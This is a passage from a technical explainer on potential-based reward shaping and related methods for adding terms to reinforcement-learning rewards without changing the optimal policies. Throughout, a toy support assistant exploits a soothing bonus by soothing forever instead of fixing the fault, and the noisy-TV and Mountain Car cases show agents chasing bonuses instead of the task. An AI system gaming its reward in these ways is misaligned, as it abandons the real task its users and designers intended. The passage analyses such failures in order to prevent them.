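The second learner's table is higher by Φ in every state, so its error contains γΦ(s′) from the next state's values and −Φ(s) from the current estimate. The two learners' errors are equal, and by induction they stay equal throughout training. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values will make the same choices from both tables. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common "softmax" rule, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

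In these cases, giving the calm user a potential of p is equivalent to starting with the belief that a calm user is worth p. Experience then corrects the belief, so a wrong potential does not affect the final answer. The terminal condition is consistent with this, because a finished episode has a value of zero and the first guess about it must match.

Wiewiora concluded that when an agent stores its values in a table, the designer may as well set the starting values and leave the reward alone. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that shaping and setting the starting values are also equivalent for neural networks, or for agents that respond to the absolute level of their values. A network has no table to fill in, so shaping is often the more practical way to supply an initial guess of the values.

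A potential equal to the optimal value function V* would be the ideal first guess. In the assistant's problem, V* is 10 whether the user is upset or calm. With those potentials, fixing earns 10 − 10 = 0 and soothing earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the reward for a single step shows which action is better. A designer who knew V* would hardly need to train the agent, but an estimate may be available. Ng and colleagues estimated V* for a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative.

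### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that the existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and extended the result to potentials that vary over time. Writing Φₜ for the potential in force at step t, the term becomes

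$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The reward must increase by a state's current potential when the agent arrives there and decrease by the same amount when the agent leaves, even if the designer has revised the potential in between. The sum of these changes then telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀), as long as the potentials stay bounded and the final one is zero.

According to Bahrpeyma, if the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding the time to the state description is enough to make the theorem apply. But if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored data, the state would have to include those as well. A guarantee about that enlarged problem does not show that the agent's optimal policies in the original problem are unchanged.

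The timing condition is easy to break when an agent learns from stored experience. Many modern methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose that the designer replaces Φ with a new potential Φ′ and updates only half of each stored reward, so that the arrival part uses Φ′ and the departure part still uses Φ. For a run that ends with potential zero, the total is now

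$$-\Phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\Phi'(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big)$$

The sum on the right rewards the agent for visiting states whose potential has risen, so it depends on the policy. If the calm user's potential has risen by q, the assistant receives an extra 0.9q for the first step it spends with a calm user, 0.81q for the second, and so on. Soothing forever yields 9q in total, which is more than the 10 for fixing at once when q exceeds about 1.11. A potential-based term with this error therefore has the same loophole as the plain bonus.

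Recomputing both potential values in every stored reward under the current potential avoids the problem. Bahrpeyma explains that the rewards then have the standard potential-based form at any given moment, though not the form they had when the agent gathered the data. Each time the potential is revised, the agent faces a problem with the same optimal policies but different values, so it has to update its estimates. The theorem does not establish how well a neural network can do this.

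### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. With the other agents' policies held fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and the added term shifts the return of all its policies by the same constant, so a change of policy that did not raise its return before still does not. Grześ cites two independent proofs. In one, all agents share the same potential function. The other, by Lu and colleagues, allows each agent its own and shows that the potential-based form is again necessary.

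A game can have several equilibria, so preserving the set of them does not guarantee the same outcome. Grześ discusses a two-step game in which the first agent can take a safe route, worth 9, or a risky one, worth 10 if the two agents then choose matching actions and −10 otherwise. Both the safe route and successful coordination are equilibria. Shaping cannot remove either, but it may affect which one the agents learn, and Devlin and Kudenko note that it can significantly improve the performance of the final joint policy.

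The condition on terminal states still applies. Without discounting, if the designer leaves a potential of 30 on the state where the agents fail to coordinate, failing to coordinate is worth 20 in training and becomes an equilibrium.

### Other changes that keep the optimal policies

In a known environment, many more changes to the reward are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described all of them for tasks with finitely many states and actions. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

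$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under R and for no others. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new problem. The designer can choose it freely, then give the right actions just enough reward to reach it and all other actions less.

For the soothing bonus, we can set Ψ to 10 for both the upset and the calm user. Fixing then gives 10, which equals Ψ. Soothing gives c + 9, which is below 10 when c is below 1, the same threshold as before.

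This condition allows many more terms than Ng and colleagues' formula, but checking it requires already knowing the optimal actions, which the agent is being trained to find. A potential-based term can be added without knowing them.

Some uses of a reward allow fewer changes. Many algorithms train a partly random policy that favours better actions according to how much better they are. Doubling the reward doubles the differences in value between actions, so it changes such a policy even though the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes each use allows, and the table gives four of their results for a fixed environment.

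| What must stay the same | Changes to the reward that keep it |
|---|---|
| The value of every action | Moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its average |
| Two standard kinds of policy that keep some randomness | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| Preferences between gambles over whole runs | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, positive scaling, and any change to steps that can never occur |
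| The set of optimal policies | Everything that meets the condition on Ψ |

The third row requires equal potentials at the starting states because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each run's total reward. This doesn't change the order of two policies that start from the same state, but it may change the order of two runs that start from different states.

A soothing bonus of 0.5 passes the test in the last row but fails the one in the second row. The assistant's best action is unchanged, but the bonus narrows the gap between fixing and soothing from 1 to 0.5, so an assistant that keeps some randomness will soothe more often. A potential-based term leaves the gap at 1.

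### Learning speed

The theorem holds whether a potential points towards the goal or away from it, but Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that the choice can make an enormous difference to learning time. Earlier work had shown that in tasks with a goal to reach, Q-learning may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal if its starting values are too low. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, it needs only polynomial time. A poor potential can therefore make a manageable task impractical to learn, even though the task's solution is unchanged.

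Neural network training usually stops short of an optimal policy, so two runs of equal length, one with shaping and one without, may end with policies that differ in both behaviour and performance.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential can determine whether an agent learns anything in the time available. If all of a learner's estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below. With a useful potential, the shaped reward is above this threshold for steps forward and below it for steps back. If the threshold doesn't separate the two, the agent may come to favour a bad action merely because it tried that action first.

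They tested this with the ideal potential, V*, on a 25-by-25 grid. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it improved quickly but took a long time to settle. A starting value of 0.01 fixed the slow settling.

Setting the starting values of a neural network is harder, so Müller and Kudenko moved the potential instead. They added b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states, which adds b to every shaped reward except the last. The best choice in their analysis is

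$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r$$

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. This shift leaves the order of the potentials unchanged.

The main grid experiment gave the agent up to 250 steps to cross from one corner to the other, with γ = 0.95. It tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 and averaged each setting over five training runs. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. The matching values were −0.05, 0 and 0.05.

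When the reward for every step was instead −1, the matching b was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, though not in every run. It requires potentials of around −20, so ending an episode anywhere earns a reward of about 20, even by running out of time. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out and never reached the goal within the training budget.

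Müller and Kudenko then trained neural networks on two standard control problems, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step. The potential was higher the more upright the pole. Shaping reliably beat training without it when b was zero or negative, but when b was positive, the agent's performance stayed close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to climb out of a valley, and loses 1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, which offsets the step penalty.

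Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalise progress when the potential varies smoothly. If a positive potential Φ rises by δ, the shaping reward γ(Φ + δ) − Φ is negative whenever δ is less than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the agent loses reward for any improvement smaller than about 0.01. A robot controller that acts 100 times a second makes many improvements that small.

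### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two ways of using an added term on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at commanded speeds. The baseline reward covered speed and turning, and penalised jerky or strenuous movement. The researchers added three common terms, which rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and legs held straight and symmetrical. In the direct form, the robot earned these rewards at every step for being in a good posture. In the potential-based form, the same quantities served as potentials, so the robot earned reward only for improving its posture.

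They ran each of the three cases ten times and compared them on the baseline reward alone. The potential-based runs learned only slightly faster and finished only slightly higher, whereas earlier studies had reported large speed-ups on simpler problems. The variance between potential-based runs was much lower, at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The two kinds of reward differed more when the researchers varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. The potential-based runs performed similarly across the range. Large weights on the direct rewards made the robot pursue posture at the expense of running. This was especially true of the reward for an upright body, since a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the robot trained with direct rewards had an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target,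 while the one trained with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639 metres.

This agrees with the theorem, but it is not a clean test of it. Jeon and colleagues found that training became unstable with the proper discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there while the learner still used 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up strict invariance. The amount they gave up is easy to work out:

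$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The robot received a true potential-based term plus a direct posture reward at one hundredth of its strength. This posture reward grows with the weight, so the combined term would eventually distort behaviour too, but only at far larger weights than a direct reward alone would.

The baseline runs also show that training can stop short of the optimum, since they earned less baseline reward than the potential-based runs. The baseline runs tended to produce a gait with the legs turned inward, which probably helped the robot avoid falls early on but hurt it in fast turns. Both kinds of added reward corrected this gait.

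### Potentials from a vision-language model

A formula for the potential may be hard to write for a robot in a cluttered kitchen. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, instead obtained potentials from vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their method gives the model two camera images and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A second, smaller model learns to score images consistently with these answers, and its score, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, becomes the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the total reward for that step stays positive even when the potential drops to zero. The potential changes as more answers come in, so the method recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each update.

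Müller and Kudenko used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and these were not very accurate. On 100 images per task, compared in every order, they picked the correct image between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time, while always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of cases.

The experiments covered seven tasks in two simulated environments, such as opening a drawer or a microwave, with five runs per setting. One comparison was with an existing method that learns a score from the same kind of answers but uses it directly as a reward. On the five tasks where the model's answers were better than chance, the potential-based version always learned faster than the agent with only the task reward, although this is a modest standard because many of the unaided runs never reached the goal. The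 direct version did about as well as the potential-based one on two of these tasks and interfered with learning on the other three. On the remaining two tasks, where the model's answers were no better than guesses, the potential-based version still did slightly better than the unaided agent, and the direct version did worse than the unaided agent.

Another experiment replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate, with 20 runs at each rate. When fewer than half of the answers were right, the agent tended to start more slowly than one without help. When about 60% or more were right, it learned faster. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential rewarded moving away from the goal, the agent eventually learned the task.

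## Can a useful term of another form be corrected so that it does no harm?

Designers often want to add terms that are not potential differences. A person teaching a robot can easily say "go right or down" but would struggle to put a number on every state. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for exploring, are rarely potential differences either. The simplest ones shrink each time the agent returns to the same state. Random Network Distillation (RND), which is more elaborate, trains one network to predict the output of another, random network and rewards the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor. Both kinds of bonus depend on what the agent has seen before as well as on the current step.

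Such bonuses can change which behaviour is optimal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict finds a screen of random images in a maze and keeps watching it. A programmer training an agent to play Pokémon ran into the same problem because the game's bushes are visually noisy. Lowering the bonus's weight until the problem disappears also weakens exploration, and it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

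### Advice as a learned potential

In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe the method and show where it goes wrong. The adviser supplies a reward $R_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ for following the advice. The agent keeps a table Φ(s,a), with an entry for each action in each state, and after every step moves the entry towards

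$$-R_{\text{adv}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

The added term is γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), computed with the latest values of Φ. Once the table has settled, Φ(s,a) equals the target above on average, so the added term equals $R_{\text{adv}}(s,a)$ on average. The agent therefore receives the intended advice in a form that looks potential-based.

The flaw is that this potential depends on the action. The added terms still telescope, but from any step onward they leave −Φ(s,a) instead of −Φ(s), so

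$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi_t(s,a)$$

where Φₜ is the table at that moment. The original proof had the starting table Φ₀ in this place. With a starting table of zeros, the leftover seemed to vanish, but that is correct only for the first step. After that, −Φ(s,a) is the advice reward that the agent expects to collect from here on. Comparing actions by Q′ therefore means comparing them by task return plus advice return, as if the designer had simply added the advice to the reward. Advice worth 2 for each soothing step would again lead the support assistant to soothe forever.

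Behboudian and colleagues repeated the original tests, a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and confirmed that good advice sped up learning. They then tested bad advice, which the original tests had not included, by rewarding moves away from the goal on a grid of four squares. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration.

The correction adds Φₜ(s,a) back when the agent chooses an action. With it, the agent overcame the bad advice, but good advice now slowed it down. Positive advice makes the table more and more negative, while the agent's value estimates come from rewards computed with earlier, less negative entries. Adding back the latest entry therefore takes away more than the advice had contributed, which discourages the advised action.

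### Fading the term out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward, learns Φ from the advice as before, and picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

Since −Φ is the expected advice reward, the second part favours advised actions. The coefficient ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which only the task values affect the choice of action.

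On the four-square grid, PIES found the shortest path despite bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. The gains from good advice were larger on the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, but the researchers did not test bad advice there. They also chose the fading speed to suit the advice, setting C to 50 for good advice and 5 for bad on the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice. Fading too slowly lets bad advice affect most of the training, while fading too quickly gives good advice little time to help.

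The guarantee also needs enough training after the fade, because fading restores the objective without undoing what the policy has learned. Suppose a designer fades a reward bonus instead of a preference over actions, and a soothing bonus of 2 has already taught the assistant to value endless soothing at 20. With the bonus gone, each full update multiplies that value by 0.9, so it takes seven updates to fall below 10, the value of fixing the fault. An assistant that still tries both actions recovers quickly. But if training has pushed the probability of fixing to one in a million, the assistant will rarely gather the experience that would correct it.

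*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested a faded bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. The researchers steadily lowered the weight on an RND bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. They concluded that the agent could have either the guarantee or the benefit of the bonus, but struggled to have both. The agent probably did well at first because the weight was lower than the standard 1, which seems to have been too high for this game.

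### Paying the bonus back within the episode

Another approach lets the agent collect its bonus for most of the episode and then takes it back. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, call their version potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). In an episode of N steps, the agent receives the bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step, when it receives

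$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

The powers of γ make up for the delay, so the discounted total is zero however long the episode lasts.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), the extension by Forbes and colleagues, allows repayment at other times. A matching function $m_{t,i}$ sets the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

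The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no repayment can come before its bonus. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 at every step, half of the first bonus might be repaid at the second step and half at the third, and all of the second bonus at the third. The third bonus has no later step, so it must be repaid immediately. The net bonus is then 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 at the second step and 1 − 0.5/0.81 − 1/0.9 − 1 = −1.73 at the third.

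| Repayment rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain bonus) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.71 |
| All at the end (PBIM) | 1 | 1 | −2.35 | 0 |
| Each bonus one step later | 1 | −0.11 | −1.11 | 0 |
| The split described above | 1 | 0.44 | −1.73 | 0 |

The rule also has to work from the middle of an episode. At step 2, the remaining rewards under PBIM are worth 1 − 0.9 × 2.35 = −1.11, which is the amount still to be subtracted for the step 1 bonus. The agent can no longer change that amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. This holds only if a bonus doesn't depend on later actions, which both methods assume. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's actions will have on future states, generally do not.

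In practice, PBIM gives a run of positive rewards followed by one large negative one, so the agent can learn to treat anything late in an episode as bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which first subtracts the average bonus. Their main test was a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for a position shrank each time the agent visited it during an episode. The table shows how many training steps the agent needed to reach the goal reliably and the average length of its episodes afterwards. The two settings also used slightly different discount factors.

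| Reward | Small bonus: training steps | Small bonus: episode length | Large bonus: training steps | Large bonus: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never reliable | – |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never reliable | – |
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

With the large bonus, PBIM succeeded only when it was normalised, although the theorem covers both versions. In a second task, walking along a cliff edge, an RND bonus distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal. Plain PBIM also failed, while normalised PBIM did as well as having no bonus.

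Late repayment helps because the agent does not immediately learn that the bonus is worthless overall. Forbes and colleagues intended the agent to follow the bonus for a while and give it up later if it conflicts with the task. But if the agent learns about the repayment before it has solved the task, it stops exploring too soon. This is their explanation for why the agent learned faster with the plain bonus in the small-bonus setting.

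Long episodes cause a more serious problem, because the penalty that cancels a bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that PBIM never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, though the researchers ran each version only once. Among the GRM rules with a fixed delay, shorter delays did better, but even the best, a one-step delay, scored significantly lower than the plain RND bonus. With a one-step delay, the agent gains only when its bonus rises from one step to the next, so it loses much of the encouragement to explore.

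### Correcting each step from value estimates

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), the method that the same researchers proposed in 2025, changes the bonus only when it would alter which actions look good. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and for the bonus, written here with subscripts R and F. For each step, it computes

$$B = V_R(s) - Q_R(s,a) + V_F(s) - \gamma V_F(s')$$

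B is the bonus at which the action's combined value would equal the current policy's combined value in that state. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, the method lowers any bonus at or above B to just below B. If the action is at least as good for the task, the method raises any bonus below B to B.

Suppose the assistant currently always fixes the fault, and soothing carries a bonus of 2. Soothing once has a task value of 9, compared with 10 for fixing, and the current policy earns no bonus, so B = 1. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1, the threshold calculated earlier. It would leave a bonus of 0.5 unchanged, even though the total bonus depends on what the assistant does. The method doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on future actions.

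The proof assumes that training never settles on a policy, such as endless soothing, where a small change would lead to something better. If the assistant soothes forever, its task value is 0 and its bonus value is 20. For fixing, B = 0 − 10 + 20 = 10, so ADOPS gives fixing a bonus of 10 and a combined value of 20, equal to that of soothing. Fixing becomes strictly better only once the assistant sometimes does it. The researchers argue that any competent algorithm explores enough to satisfy the assumption. An agent that has almost stopped exploring may not satisfy it.

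The correction also depends on accurate value estimates. If the assistant wrongly estimates the task value of soothing at 10.5, ADOPS classes soothing as good for the task and leaves the full bonus of 2 in place. Such errors are common early in training, so the researchers also tried a version called ADOPES, which starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the correction as the estimates improve.

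In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per method, all the ADOPS versions finished with higher average scores than plain RND and beat the faded bonus by a wide margin. Only ADOPES was significantly better than RND (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since it comes from one game and the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for testing three versions. A better score also doesn't show that the agent reached an optimal policy, which is what the proof is about.

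### A potential on what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to subtracting the whole bonus when an episode ends, because much of what an agent gains by exploring is knowledge that lasts beyond the episode. They instead define the potential as a function of the agent's state of knowledge.

Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state contains the physical state and the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed. A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger problem because it chooses each action based on the full history. The value of a state is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing, plus what the information adds. Searching an empty part of a maze has information value because it narrows the search. A bonus for unpredictability overstates the information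 value of watching random images, which is zero if the images can't help the agent earn more reward.

The added term is $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, where the potential φ measures how desirable the history is. Lidayan and colleagues proved that terms of this form, and no others, are guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged. The result applies directly to meta-learning, where an outer training process produces the learning algorithm. In their test, a learner had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. Rewarding it for pulling the first lever that had paid made it stick with that lever even when it was the worse one. Using the number of such pulls as the potential instead made meta-learning faster than it was without shaping, and it still reached the best strategy.

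In ordinary training, which looks for a good policy in a single environment, a potential on knowledge must also never fall and must have an upper limit. If φ runs from 0 to 1, it can then rise by 0.01 or more at most 100 times during training. After the last such rise, the bonus can no longer give any policy much advantage, so the best policy for the combined reward eventually becomes as close to optimal for the task as one likes. The theorem gives no time by which this happens, and a designer may not be able to tell whether the agent is about to discover something new.

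If φ keeps its level K when an episode ends, the problem that Grześ found with terminal potentials returns. Each step lowers the agent's reward by (1 − γ)K, so the agent gains by finishing sooner.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this form in Mountain Car. Rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning, perhaps because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back. When the potential was instead a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

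Many bonuses need redesigning before they fit. Prediction error goes up and down, so it can't serve directly as a potential that never falls. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting the curiosity bonus in two. An ordinary potential would use a fixed model's prediction error to mark unfamiliar states. A knowledge potential would record the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, so watching a noisy screen could not keep raising it.

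### Tuning the term by the task return

A designer can also leave the form of the term open and adjust it according to results. An inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, and an outer loop changes the reward to improve the task return of the policy that comes out. With x for the adjustable parts of the reward, such as the weight on a bonus, this bi-level problem is

$$\max_x\; J_R\big(\pi^*(x)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*(x) \in \arg\max_\pi\, J_{R+F_x}(\pi)$$

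Bahrpeyma cites reward-design methods of this kind going back to 2010. They search for an x whose optimal policy also does well at the task, rather than preserving the optimal policies for every x.

Running the inner loop to completion before each adjustment takes a lot of computation. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that updates the policy, the value estimates and the reward together, with the reward changing more slowly. It also avoids the second derivatives needed to calculate the outer gradient directly. The algorithm includes a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the inner problem easier to analyse, and gradually removes it. If several policies are optimal for the final reward, the algorithm in theory selects the most random one.

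Zeng and colleagues proved that the method converges to a stationary point of the original problem, where small changes to x make no first-order difference to the outer objective. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and enough exploration to keep visiting every state. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the tenth power of 1/error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000. Keeping the bonus for randomness lowers this factor to 8, but the solution may then be poor for the original problem. In experiments on a small grid and on training a small language model to write happy tweets, the method found better solutions than comparable algorithms.

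A stationary point can still be a bad reward. The assistant's task return is 10 for every soothing bonus below 1 and 0 for every bonus above 1. If an outer loop starts at 2, small changes to the bonus don't affect the task return, so the loop doesn't move the bonus towards 1. The theorem doesn't cover this example because the assistant's episodes end, but similar flat regions can occur wherever the best policy changes in jumps. A designer can guard against the worst outcome by also training an agent with no added term and keeping the tuned reward only if the policy it produces earns more task return.

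## How much task performance can an added term cost?

A soothing bonus of 1.01 cost the assistant its whole task return, while a bonus of 0.99 cost it nothing. Designers rarely know a problem well enough to find such a threshold in advance, but they can put a ceiling on the loss with very little information. Let π* be an optimal policy for the task reward R, and π′ an optimal policy for the training reward R + λF. The performance loss L is

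$$L = J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi')$$

$$= \big[J_R(\pi^*) + \lambda J_F(\pi^*)\big] - \big[J_R(\pi') + \lambda J_F(\pi')\big] + \lambda\big[J_F(\pi') - J_F(\pi^*)\big]$$

$$\le \lambda\big[J_F(\pi') - J_F(\pi^*)\big]$$

The last step holds because π′ has the highest training return of all policies, so the first bracket can't exceed the second. The loss is therefore at most λ times the extra auxiliary return the agent gets by following π′ instead of π*.

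If training stops δ short of the best possible training return, the first bracket can exceed the second by at most δ, and the ceiling rises by δ. The argument holds when $J_F$ is any number that a designer attaches to a policy, including a penalty that depends on the action probabilities.

### Turning the inequality into a number

Before training, nobody knows the two auxiliary returns. But if |F| never exceeds b, every auxiliary return lies between −b/(1 − γ) and b/(1 − γ), so

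$$L \le \frac{2\lambda b}{1-\gamma}$$

If F always lies between 0 and b, as with a reward for trust on a scale from 0 to 1, the ceiling is half as high. If episodes last at most T steps, the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, or T when γ = 1.

In the assistant's bonus, F is 0 or 1, so the ceiling is 10c. At c = 1.01 the ceiling is 10.1 and the actual loss is 10. A ceiling that holds for every task and depends only on λ, b and γ therefore could not be much lower. At c = 0.99 the ceiling is 9.9 although the loss is zero, and at c = 2 the ceiling is 20, twice the most the assistant can lose.

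The table shows how the ceiling grows with the horizon for λ = 0.1 and |F| ≤ 1.

| Discount factor γ | Task that never ends | Episodes of at most 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 3.64 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 3.96 |
| 1 | No ceiling | 4 |

A ceiling of 20 on the loss is no help when the task is worth only 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, the designer would need a weight of 0.005. Some of the ceiling's growth is real, since raising γ to 0.99 also lowered the assistant's threshold from 1 to 0.1. In most tasks, though, the formula overstates the possible loss, because it assumes that π′ collects the largest possible bonus at every step forever and that π* collects the largest possible penalty.

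For potential-based terms, the formula can greatly overestimate the possible loss in task performance. When the calm user's potential was 100, the shaping reward reached a magnitude of 100, so the formula gives a ceiling of 2,000 at γ = 0.9. The original inequality gives a ceiling of 0, because every policy has the same auxiliary return.

After training, a designer can get a tighter bound on the loss in task performance by measuring the auxiliary return the agent collects. If F is never negative, $J_F(\pi^*)$ is at least zero, so the loss is at most $\lambda J_F(\pi') + \delta$. An assistant trained with a bonus of 0.5 fixes the fault at once and collects no bonus, so if it has reached its training optimum, it has lost no task performance.

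### When the loss has to be zero

When there are finitely many deterministic policies, their best task return exceeds the next-best by some gap. If the ceiling on the loss is smaller than this gap, the loss is zero. Any deterministic policy that is optimal for the training reward loses either nothing or at least the gap, and the ceiling rules out a loss that large. Randomised optimal policies only mix actions that are optimal in training, so they lose nothing either.

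Suppose the assistant's state doesn't record the user's mood. Its only deterministic policies are then to fix at once, for a task return of 10, and to soothe forever, for a return of 0. The gap is 10, and the ceiling of 10c is below it exactly when c is below 1, which is the true threshold. If the state does record the mood, the assistant can also soothe once and then fix, for a return of 9. The gap between the best two returns is then only 1, so the guarantee covers only bonuses below 0.1, although the true threshold is still 1.

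Checking each policy separately recovers it. The policy of soothing once loses 1 unit of task return and gains 1 unit of auxiliary return, so by the inequality it cannot be the training optimum when c is below 1. This check is impractical in a large problem. The gap is also often tiny there, because two policies may differ only in a state that the agent rarely visits.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

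Designers often start with a reference policy that already behaves reasonably and penalise the agent for moving away from it. Language-model training usually bases this penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an output and the reference policy's. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and has no upper limit.

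With D(π) for the divergence of π from the reference and β for the penalty's weight, the agent maximises $J_R(\pi) - \beta D(\pi)$. This is an auxiliary term with $J_F = -D$, so

$$L \le \beta\big[D(\pi^*) - D(\pi')\big] \le \beta D(\pi^*)$$

The loss in task performance is at most β times the divergence of the task-optimal policy from the reference. If several policies are task-optimal, the designer can use the one closest to the reference to calculate this bound.

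For example, a model might answer a single question and receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference model is right once in a million attempts, the closest policy that is always right has a divergence from it of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At β = 0.05, the loss in task reward is therefore at most 0.69. The actual loss is far smaller. The best penalised policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so it is right 99.8% of the time. At β = 0.072, the upper bound on the loss is about 1 and the model is right only about half the time. At β = 0.1, it is right about 2% of the time.

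If the reference never gives a correct answer, the divergence is infinite and sets no upper limit on the loss in task performance. The penalised agent can't learn the answer at any positive β.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. With n actions, the entropy of a choice runs from 0, when the agent is certain to take one action, to ln n, when all are equally likely. For a bonus of weight α, the ceiling is

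$$L \le \frac{\alpha \ln n}{1-\gamma}$$

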